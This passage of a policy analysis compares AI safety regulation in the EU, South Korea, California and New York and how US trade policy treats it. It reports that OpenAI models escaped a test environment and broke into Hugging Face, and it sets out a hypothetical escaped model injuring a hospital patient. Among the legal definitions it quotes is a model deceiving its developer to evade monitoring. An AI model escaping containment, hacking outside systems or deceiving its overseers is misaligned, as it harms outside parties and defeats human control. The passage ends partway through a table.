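Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The investigation consisted of asking questions, and the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

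In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open its first cases that month, though the decision might slip to January, according to Faisal. The Commission said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies would have a serious legal defense. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Commission officials reply that the exemption no longer applies once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. The defense also seems weaker for models already on sale, and according to Faisal, Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an unreleased test model.

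The AI Office would have to argue this with a fairly small staff. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Some Europeans think the office has been too slow. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

### Washington's response

The US government does not appear to have publicly protested any of these requests. The nearest thing to a response came on September 1, 2026, when Kratsios launched a set of "Carolina Principles" at a G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, urging governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He said policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*.

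The principles conflict with the idea behind the AI Act, but they are about new rules, and the Act was already two years old. Kratsios presented them to the whole G20, and Stan reports no demand on the EU and no mention of tariffs. Virkkunen, who was at the same meeting, replied that the differences between the two systems were "not so big" in practice, because American states and courts were producing similar protections. US officials have also resisted an international agreement on AI security, which Virkkunen has promised to keep pursuing.

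US officials were still pressing the EU over the DMA at the time. Their reported warning about steel tariffs came in October, just as the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. US officials were clearly following European technology enforcement, but they complained only about the DMA.

American officials may be waiting for a fine, since the requests have so far required little from American developers beyond some lawyers' time. The companies are also awkward to defend because the break-in was at Hugging Face, which is itself an American business, based in New York. An official who called the inquiry an attack on American business would have to explain why Europe should ignore the break-in.

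The pressure could also be working without any new protest. Von der Leyen's Commission has yet to decide whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries don't follow, according to a New York Times report that Uuk cites. The AI Act's existing duties don't depend on that decision, but the Commission would set the size of any fine. If it opens its first cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to decide how much to fine two American companies while the steel tariffs are still under negotiation.

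## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has an AI law with safety duties, a bill to regulate online platforms, and government tenders for AI equipment that exclude American companies. US officials have complained about the bill and the tenders. They do not appear to have complained about the safety duties, although American trade groups had listed the AI law as a Korean trade barrier.

### What the Act requires

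The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) calls South Korea the first country to set formal safety requirements for the most advanced AI. This is true of individual countries, but the EU had already set such requirements.

The frontier safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of these systems may have to follow a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The threshold is ten times the EU's and the same as California's. A 1-trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens of text would cross it, at about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the ministry also considers whether a system uses state-of-the-art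 technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in operation, Korean or foreign, met the criteria.

A second set of duties covers "high-impact" AI, whatever its size. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation of the law, lists the areas covered, such as public services and student assessment. Companies in these areas must manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight. Koreans still disagree about how far this category extends. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won said in November 2026 that it was unclear which companies owed which duties.

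Companies must also tell users in advance that they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI. They must label realistic generated images, video and audio, with clearer labels on material that people can download or share.

A foreign AI company without an office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
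- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

A company may also need a local representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. The ministry expected the requirement to affect OpenAI and Google, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

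The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a breach of the safety duties, the ministry can fine a company only after it disobeys an order to fix the problem. The ministry has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. This grace period ends in January 2027. On December 8 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it because the detailed standards were still unsettled, according to the Electronic Times (2026).

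### How the Commerce Department describes it

The International Trade Administration, the part of the US Commerce Department that helps exporters, has published two pages of guidance on the Act. Its *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* (2025) called the law an opportunity and "a potential regulatory challenge". The agency told companies with comments on the coming regulations to contact the Korean ministry, and did not offer to take up their complaints itself.

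After the law took effect, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advised companies to work out which category their products fall into, prepare notices in Korean and document their safeguards before launch. It described the Act as "distinct from the more prescriptive EU model" and said South Korea remained an attractive market. It explained the duties for the largest systems without criticizing them and did not call for Korea to remove any part of the law.

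This is only modest evidence of US policy, because export advisers have to explain foreign laws whether or not the US government supports them, and they don't negotiate trade agreements. But their department had received objections to the Act. On August 19, 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and four other groups wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about Korean digital trade barriers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Six Organizations Including CCIA Send Letter to US Secretary of Commerce*, they listed EU-style AI legislation alongside the platform bill, cloud security certification and limits on map data.

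Two months later CCIA (2025) placed the draft rules for applying the Act among measures that "unduly target and discriminate against U.S. firms". Its detailed comments focused on transparency, the scope of high-impact AI and impact assessments. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) came closer to attacking the frontier duties. It criticized "blunt obligations such as labeling and compute thresholds" and reporting rules that concentrate on process instead of performance. The US government could have taken much of a complaint about Korean safety duties from what industry had already written.

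### What USTR complained about instead

USTR's 2026 NTE report has ten pages on South Korea, three more than the year before. They include a new section on AI infrastructure. In May 2025 the science ministry opened tenders for cloud services and GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, but let only Korean companies bid. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) describes this complaint and several others:

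- A new security framework could make public bodies keep most of their data on physically separate networks, which would make it harder for American cloud companies to serve them.
- Public bodies must buy network equipment that uses Korean encryption methods, so American suppliers have to build special versions for one country.
- By the end of 2025, South Korea had not approved a single request to export location data.

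Asia Business Daily reports that USTR also criticized an older cloud certification scheme, proposed network usage fees and the platform bills. USTR argued that the platform bills may burden global platforms more than other companies, even if the rules formally cover every company. It made much the same argument against European digital taxes.

These complaints vary in strength. A tender closed to foreign companies openly discriminates against them, although Kim (2026) defended the policy on security grounds in *The United States Sets Its Sights on Korea’s AI Infrastructure*. Kim also argued that network fees would treat companies more equally, because the Korean internet company Naver already pays them and Google does not. The map complaint was out of date when USTR published it, because Seoul had conditionally approved Google's request in early 2026, 19 years after Google first asked.

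The AI Basic Act does not appear in any published account of USTR's complaints about South Korea, including the review by St. Louis, so USTR probably left it out. But the trade groups had complained about the Act in the same letter as the platform bill, map data and cloud certification, all of which USTR included.

### The pledge of November 2025

Washington had already obtained a promise on digital rules. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting with President Lee* (2025), issued after Trump's state visit to South Korea in October, the two governments pledged that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital services laws, including those on network usage fees and online platforms. They also promised to make it easier to move data, including location data, across borders. KEI's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade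 Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers* notes that the previous version of the deal had no digital measures.

The pledge seems to have slowed the platform legislation, but it did not end the effort. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Korean newspaper, expected the government and ruling party to put the Online Platform Act on hold, although President Lee Jae-myung had promised it in his election campaign. In March 2026 the app developers' group ACT (2026) wrote to US officials about several platform proposals. It argued that lower revenue thresholds might make one of them look neutral, but that the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, would still focus on foreign companies. In November CCIA (2026) still complained about the "Platform Fairness Bill", along with cloud access, competition enforcement and network fees, but this time it did not mention the AI Basic Act.

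Some evidence supports the charge of biased enforcement. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026) found that from 2016 to 2025 the average competition fine on an American company was 21 times the average on a Korean one. But abuse-of-dominance cases accounted for 87% of the American fines, and without them the average American fine was three times the Korean one. Differences in company size could explain much of that gap, since South Korea bases these fines largely on the sales involved. The comparison still gives American companies a reason to worry about expanding the competition regulator's powers, but the AI Basic Act gives its powers to the science ministry instead.

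The two governments disagree about what the pledge covers. On April 27, 2026, USTR singled out South Korea as the only country with network usage fees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Singles Out Korea Over Network Usage Fee Policy* (2026). A Korean presidential official replied that the country had passed no law to enforce such fees and was standing by its pledge, The Korea Times reported.

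The pledge could cover AI laws even though it does not name them, because the word "including" leaves its list open and an AI model sold over the internet is presumably a digital service. The United States would not have to show discrimination, since the pledge also covers "unnecessary barriers". US officials could therefore cite the fact sheet against the AI Basic Act, though no one seems to have done so.

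### The Coupang petition and Greer's "outcomes"

On January 22, 2026, the day the AI Basic Act took effect, two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, asked USTR to open a Section 301 case against South Korea. Their *Section 301 Petition* (2026) accused the Korean government of discriminating against Coupang, an online retailer in which the firms hold shares. Coupang does most of its business in South Korea but has an American parent company. Korean authorities were investigating Coupang over a leak of data from more than 30 million customer accounts.

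The firms withdrew the petition on March 9, as USTR's 45 days to decide on it were ending. The withdrawal followed discussions with USTR that Kim describes as constructive in *US investors withdraw petition against South Korean government over Coupang*. In a statement published by Energy Daily, the firms said that USTR expected to open broader investigations, including into discrimination against American technology companies, which would make their petition redundant. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists the Coupang matter only as a petition, with no opening date. Since private investors filed the petition and USTR never took it up, it does not count as a US government objection on the six-level scale.

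USTR did open a case that included South Korea two days later, but it was about excess manufacturing capacity. South Korea's trade negotiator, Yeo Han-koo, said Coupang was not the reason for the case, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Launches Section 301 Probe* (2026).

South Korea was also a target of the draft Section 301 actions that Greer mentioned to Congress in April, when he said he wanted "outcomes" on digital regulation. The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU* (2026) links his remarks to Korean rules that could affect platform operators such as Google, X and Meta. South Korea's new AI law had taken effect three months earlier, but the article reports no complaint from Greer about it.

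In November, USTR proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods in the excess capacity case and warned that the rate could rise to 25% if talks failed or South Korea broke its commitments, according to *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026). If those commitments include the digital pledge, a Korean platform law could lead to a higher tariff on cars without a separate digital investigation.

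### Does Washington tolerate the safety duties?

The table shows the clearest US government objection to each Korean policy, leaving aside Greer's general warning about draft actions.

| Korean policy | Status | Clearest US objection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform bills | Not passed | Pledge in the fact sheet | 3 |
| Network usage fees | No law as of April 2026 | Pledge in the fact sheet | 3 |
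| Limits on exporting map data | First approval in early 2026 | Pledge on location data | 3 |
| Online content law | Passed December 2025 | State Department criticism | 2 |
| GPU and cloud tenders | Held in May 2025 | NTE listing | 1 |
| AI Basic Act's safety duties | In force, fines deferred | None known | None |

The online content law penalizes platforms and others that spread false information. Republican members of Congress were still attacking it in August 2026, when the Korean government denied that the law discriminated against American companies (Bahk 2026, *Korea denies 'fake news' law discriminates against US tech firms*).

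The contrast with the platform bills is the best evidence that Washington sees the safety duties differently. US officials have been silent about the AI law, even though it is already in force. The lack of enforcement cannot fully explain that silence, because they fought the platform bills for more than a year without waiting for South Korea to pass them.

But the AI Basic Act has given American companies very little to complain about. The platform bills could change how Google and Apple make money in South Korea, whereas the Act's duties for frontier models may not yet apply to any model, and its maximum fine is low. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business even praised the Act as a reference case for regulation elsewhere, in a first year when the government emphasized guidance over punishment. So the Korean case supports a fairly narrow conclusion,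 that Washington will leave alone a safety law that costs companies little and is lightly enforced. It is much weaker evidence of how Washington would treat a law that could take a model off the market.

If the fines stay at $20,000, the end of the grace period will be only a slightly better test. An order to suspend a popular AI service would matter far more to its developer than the fine.

The domestic representative rule is probably the easiest part of the Act to challenge, because it applies only to foreign companies. The US-Korea free trade agreement bars each country from requiring the other's service suppliers to open a representative office as a condition of selling across the border. South Korea could answer that a legal representative is not an office, and that regulators need someone to contact when a company has no Korean address. If the United States won, South Korea could drop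 the requirement and keep all of the Act's safety duties.

The Act is also expanding to cover more subjects. Under an amendment in effect since July 2026, public bodies must give priority consideration to AI products and services, according to Edaily (2026). If they mostly choose Korean suppliers, this could add to the US complaint about procurement. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the government decided in November to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new AI laws. If USTR lists the AI Basic Act in a later report, it may be objecting to the purchasing preference rather than to risk assessments.

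## Digital clauses in the reciprocal trade agreements

South Korea's pledge on digital rules is not binding, but the United States has also signed ten reciprocal trade agreements that will bind the other government once they take effect. All ten ban discriminatory digital services taxes and discrimination against American digital products, and nearly all cover digital services too. None appears to have a clause on AI safety. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compares the digital clauses under headings such as platform regulation, payments for news, encryption and source code, but has no heading for AI rules.

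### What the partners promised

The ten partners are Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. Each promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". A tax discriminates in law if its text treats American companies worse, and in fact if the text is neutral but the burden falls mainly on them. A partner may still tax digital revenue, but USTR would presumably object to a copy of the French tax, because it ruled that France's neutral thresholds discriminate.

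The partners also promised not to discriminate against American digital services (presumably including AI models) or digitally distributed products, though Bangladesh's promise covers only the products. In all ten agreements, the phrase "in law or in fact" applies only to taxes, not to this promise. The agreements with Argentina and Malaysia repeat it for value-added taxes.

Of the ten partners, only Malaysia has a reservation. A footnote to its promise on digital services in the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, states that "Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest". The footnote starts with "For greater certainty", which treaty drafters normally use to clarify a clause, not to create an exception. A trade law blog post, *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026), suggests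 that the footnote may have little value. Malaysia could still cite it in defense of a safety law.

The United States' trading partners make most of the promises. Taiwan's agreement, for instance, records that the United States has no measures that discriminate against Taiwanese digital services, but the United States makes no promise to avoid them in future.

Where Washington disliked a particular kind of rule, it sometimes got a specific promise:

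- Malaysia will stop making American social media and cloud companies pay 6% of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund.
- Bangladesh will amend or repeal rules that require companies to make encrypted messages traceable and hand over encryption keys.
- Indonesia will exempt American companies from local content requirements.
- Cambodia will not introduce a digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce".

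Cambodia's promise is the most useful comparison for AI. It uses wording from Section 301 and forbids a type of law that Cambodia had not yet introduced. The US could have asked for a similar promise about AI safety laws, even from countries that had none. The US had reason to consider this, since its diplomats had protested against the EU's code of practice in April 2025, six months before Cambodia and Malaysia signed.

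Washington plainly dislikes platform regulation, but the other nine agreements have no such clause on it. American negotiators may have thought the general promise not to discriminate was enough for both subjects.

### Which agreements are in force

It is unclear whether any of the ten has taken effect. Soon after the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, *The New Containment Doctrine*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the six agreements signed with Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia were not in force.

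Before an agreement takes effect, both governments must finish their domestic procedures and notify each other. The wait after these notices ranges from none for Cambodia to 90 days for Indonesia. El Salvador signed its agreement on January 29, 2026, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Signs the U.S.–El Salvador Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). That agreement takes effect only five days after the notices, so it could have started without much publicity.

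Guatemala's agreement was still pending in late July, according to Prensa Libre's *Sectores productores y exportadores a la expectativa por próximas decisiones arancelarias* (2026). In October, Guatemalan business groups said the country had to reform 20 laws to comply, according to Prensa Libre's *Guatemala debe reformar 20 leyes para cumplir acuerdo comercial con EE. UU* (2026). Taiwan signed its agreement on February 12, but the Global Taiwan Institute expected legislative approval to be the greatest challenge.

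More agreements may follow. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) list nine frameworks for further deals, including with Japan, India, Vietnam and Switzerland. Trump and Thailand's prime minister said on November 17 that they had substantially concluded an agreement, but Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026) notes that their statement gave no tariff rates or start date.

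### Source code, technology and testing

All ten agreements bar the partner country from demanding an American company's source code as a condition of doing business there. The Trump administration has thus returned to a position that the Biden administration dropped at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

The new agreements base their source code clauses on the source code article of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement. They copy its exception for regulators almost word for word, but their ban is broader.

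| | US-Mexico-Canada Agreement | New reciprocal agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | All three countries | The partner only |
| What a government may not demand | Source code, and algorithms expressed in it | "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" |
| When the ban applies | As a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software | As a condition for doing business in the country |
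| What regulators and courts may still demand | Source code and algorithms, for a specific investigation, inspection or case | The same |

The ban in the new agreements covers much more than the exception does. The exception lets a regulator investigating an incident ask for source code if it protects the code from disclosure. But much of what matters in an AI model lies in its parameters, which are not source code in the ordinary sense. They are probably "technology" or "proprietary knowledge", which the exception does not mention. A regulator that demanded a copy of the model could therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that demanded its training code.

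Disclosure duties like California's should be as safe under the reciprocal trade agreements as under the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, especially since California lets companies omit trade secrets from what they publish.

Compulsory outside testing is more open to challenge. If a partner required an independent evaluation before release, as the EU's code does with some exceptions, an American developer could complain that it had to "provide access to a particular technology" to do business. The clause's exception for regulators and courts might not help, because it does not mention private evaluators. The partner could answer that evaluators need only use the model, much as customers do, and that using a product is not access to the technology behind it. This answer works for ordinary testing but not for deeper tests that require access to the model's parameters.

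The US objected to outside testing in its protest against the EU code, and the technology clause could support the same objection elsewhere. Nothing suggests that the clause's drafters had AI testing in mind.

The partners also have less room for exceptions than members of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which allows digital measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, subject to conditions. The World Trade Institute's treaty page *Argentina* (2026) gives the main text of Argentina's agreement, which has no general exception of that kind. A Canadian regulator could therefore defend a strict AI safety rule on grounds that an Argentine regulator would not have.

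The clauses on testing and certification are mostly not relevant to AI safety rules because they cover goods. Argentina, for example, must admit American goods that meet US or international standards without requiring further certification. Such clauses could apply to a robot or a medical device with AI in it, but probably not to a chatbot that people use over the internet. CCIA calls them particularly relevant to "AI-enabled technologies", but its examples are mainly hardware, cloud infrastructure and connected devices.

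Most of the agreements also require a partner to publish drafts of new rules, consult the public (including foreign companies), and consider the comments. This would let American developers argue against an AI safety bill early, but not block it.

### If Indonesia copied California's law

Indonesia is the largest economy among the six signatories that CSIS examined. If Indonesia copied SB 53, the law's main duties would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The count below is rough because most developers do not publish how much computation they use.

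| Developers | Nationality | Revenue above $500 million | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | American | Yes | Likely |
| Amazon, Microsoft | American | Yes | Unclear |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Chinese | Yes | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot | Chinese | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral AI | French | Unclear | Probably not |
| Indonesian developers | Indonesian | Some parent companies | Very unlikely |

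The law would apply to five developers on the narrowest count, all of them American. If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had also crossed the compute threshold, it would apply to eight, five of them (63%) American. Neither count includes an Indonesian company.

The wording about discrimination "in law" and "in fact" applies only to taxes, so it would not cover a safety law. For digital services, Indonesia promised only not to "discriminate" against American ones. If the tax wording did apply, the law would not discriminate "in law", because its text would not mention nationality, but whether it discriminated "in fact" would be a serious question, especially if all five covered developers were American.

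It is unclear how much this difference in wording matters, and no one has litigated these clauses yet. Indonesia could argue that the difference is meaningful because the negotiators included "in law or in fact" in the tax article but not in the article on digital services. But trade law often treats unequal effects as discrimination even without those words. Under the WTO's services agreement, identical rules can count as less favorable treatment if they give domestic suppliers a competitive advantage. The blog post raises the same question of whether "discriminate" refers to a law's effect or its intent, and whether a legitimate purpose counts.

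The United States would have a decent argument based on competition. Suppose an American company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a Chinese rival gets similar results with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by training a model half the size on the same amount of text. Both sell chatbots to the same Indonesian banks, and the chatbots may be equally dangerous. But only the American company exceeds the compute threshold, so only it has to publish a safety framework, report incidents and risk fines. USTR could argue that the threshold measures how Americans build models rather than how dangerous the models are.

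Indonesia's best reply is that the threshold follows risk as well as any simple rule can and would impose the same duties on a Chinese company that crossed it. Indonesia also has no frontier developer of its own to protect, whereas France had local internet companies below its tax threshold. Indonesia could add that it took the rule from California, where several of the affected companies have their headquarters.

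The reply seems stronger to me-too objections about compute than about revenue.

These are complaints that a rival should have the same duties. Computation has some connection to what a model can do, but a company's revenue has very little, and the revenue threshold is mainly there to spare small developers the cost of complying. Indonesia could reduce the risk of a challenge by dropping the revenue threshold and keeping the computation threshold. Indonesia would probably have the better case, provided that its lawmakers did not talk about targeting American companies, as some Europeans did over the DMA.

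The answer could differ elsewhere, because the partners made different promises about services in general.

| Partners | Promise on services | Effect on a neutral safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Cambodia, Indonesia, Jordan, Taiwan | No new barriers that treat American suppliers worse than domestic or other foreign ones | Allowed unless it discriminates |
| Bangladesh | No discrimination, except where all its other trade agreements leave it free | Allowed unless it discriminates, with more room for exceptions |
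| Malaysia | The same commitments it makes in trade agreements with other countries, leaving aside ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Depends on those agreements |
| Ecuador | No new barriers that "restrict" American suppliers | Open to challenge even if it treats everyone alike |
| El Salvador, Guatemala | None in these agreements | Only the promise on digital services applies |

Ecuador has the least freedom to pass AI safety laws. The United States would need to show only that such a law was a new barrier and restricted American suppliers, not that it favored anyone. A duty to file a report may be too light to count as a barrier, but a power to take models off the market would be hard to defend.

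American industry expects the general promises on services to help AI companies. CCIA welcomed Taiwan's promises as a way to "lock in a more open market" for new services such as "AI-enabled applications".

### Containing the DMA

CSIS argues that the digital clauses are meant to stop other countries from copying the EU's DMA. The Trump administration could not get the EU to repeal its rules, so it used tariffs to extract promises from smaller economies before they wrote similar ones. Most of the clauses do not mention platform regulation, but CSIS considers them "clearly aimed at DMA-style frameworks." It thinks they are deliberately vague so that Washington can decide what counts as discrimination.

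Cambodia's promise on digital competition supports this argument, although CSIS does not discuss it. Some of the other evidence is weaker. CSIS infers that the US toughened its terms later because other agreements lack Malaysia's footnote, but Cambodia signed an agreement without the footnote on the same day as Malaysia. CSIS also presents the Section 301 case against Brazil as a response to the digital markets bill that Brazil's government sent to Congress in September 2025, but USTR had already opened the case in July.

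The same strategy could work against laws copied from the EU AI Act, since the promise not to discriminate covers any kind of digital rule. But CSIS does not mention AI safety laws, and its account of Washington's motives is about platforms.

CSIS doubts that the strategy will achieve much. The six signatories it studied have far smaller digital markets than the EU, Brazil or South Korea, and Brazil has not withdrawn its bill despite American pressure. CSIS also asks how the US would enforce the clauses without emergency tariffs, whether partners could challenge enforcement at the WTO, and whether a later administration would try to enforce them.

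The first of these doubts is partly justified. Bangladesh's agreement lets the US bring back its 2025 "reciprocal" tariff if Bangladesh breaks a promise, but the Supreme Court has removed the legal basis for that tariff. Section 301 remains available, as CSIS acknowledges. If these deals count as trade agreements under that statute, a breach would generally oblige USTR to act, so USTR would have a stronger legal basis for tariffs against a partner that signed one than against a country that signed nothing.

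The agreements also do not set up a panel to decide disputes. A government that "considers" that the other has broken a promise can take action under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Indonesia could make every argument above about compute thresholds and risk, but USTR would judge them.

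## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption

California and New York have passed frontier AI safety laws, and the Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. A foreign government accused of unfair AI rules could point to the state laws, and the administration could reply that it opposes them too. The state laws weaken a charge of discrimination, but they require much less than the EU does, so they mainly help governments that impose fairly light safety duties. Federal officials have criticized this kind of state law, but they do not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court.

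### What the two states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)). He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he presented the new law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

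The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
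- publish a report when it releases a frontier model, summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- report critical safety incidents to the same office

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve specific conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

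California lets developers decide most of what goes in their frameworks. For example, a framework has to describe the company's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require the company to hire any. A large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check what they claim. The weakness is that a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

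Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

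The amended RAISE Act, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), copies most of SB 53 nearly word for word, but it sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and higher penalties for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. Large developers must pay that office's costs and file a statement every two years that names their main owners. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

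More state rules may follow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would require the new office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

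### Where the EU asks for more

The table compares the main duties on large developers. The EU column combines the AI Act with its code of practice.

| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, though a developer can contest it | Yes, but the EU's is lower |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | None | States only |
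| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office, with summaries published where needed | Yes |
| Risk assessment | Summary published by the time of release | The same | Report to the AI Office before release | Yes |
| Risks covered | Mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | The same | Also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Partly |
| Outside evaluation | Developer describes its own approach | The same | Required, with exceptions | EU only |
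| First incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
| Copyright policy | No | No | Yes | EU only |
| Power to take an unsafe model off the market | No | No | Yes | EU only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but the EU's is far higher |
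| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | |

The basic duties are the same in all three places. The biggest difference is the penalty for not complying. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation in California.

California and New York require more public disclosure than the EU. They make developers publish their safety frameworks, where competitors can read them, though companies may remove trade secrets first. The EU lets developers share most of their safety documents only with the regulator. Anyone who complains that the EU's paperwork exposes American know-how would therefore have to explain why reporting confidentially to the EU is worse than publishing in California. US officials might answer that they don't trust a foreign regulator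 to keep secrets, as USTR implied in 2024 when it complained about source code.

### One incident under three sets of rules

SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, thinks the omission was a mistake.

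The reason lies in how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

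The break-in had no reported casualties, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply. Even that one may not fit, because breaking out of a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone, and OpenAI was running security tests at the time. New York's law uses the same four definitions, so the result would have been the same had it been in force. The EU's code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, although OpenAI could argue that the AI Act's exemption for testing applies.

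A more harmful incident would trigger all three. Suppose that in 2027 a model escapes in a similar way, disrupts a hospital's computers and injures a patient. The developer learns all this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1. It has well over $500 million in revenue and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model.

| Regime | Why the incident counts | First report due | Maximum penalty for not reporting |
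|---|---|---|---|
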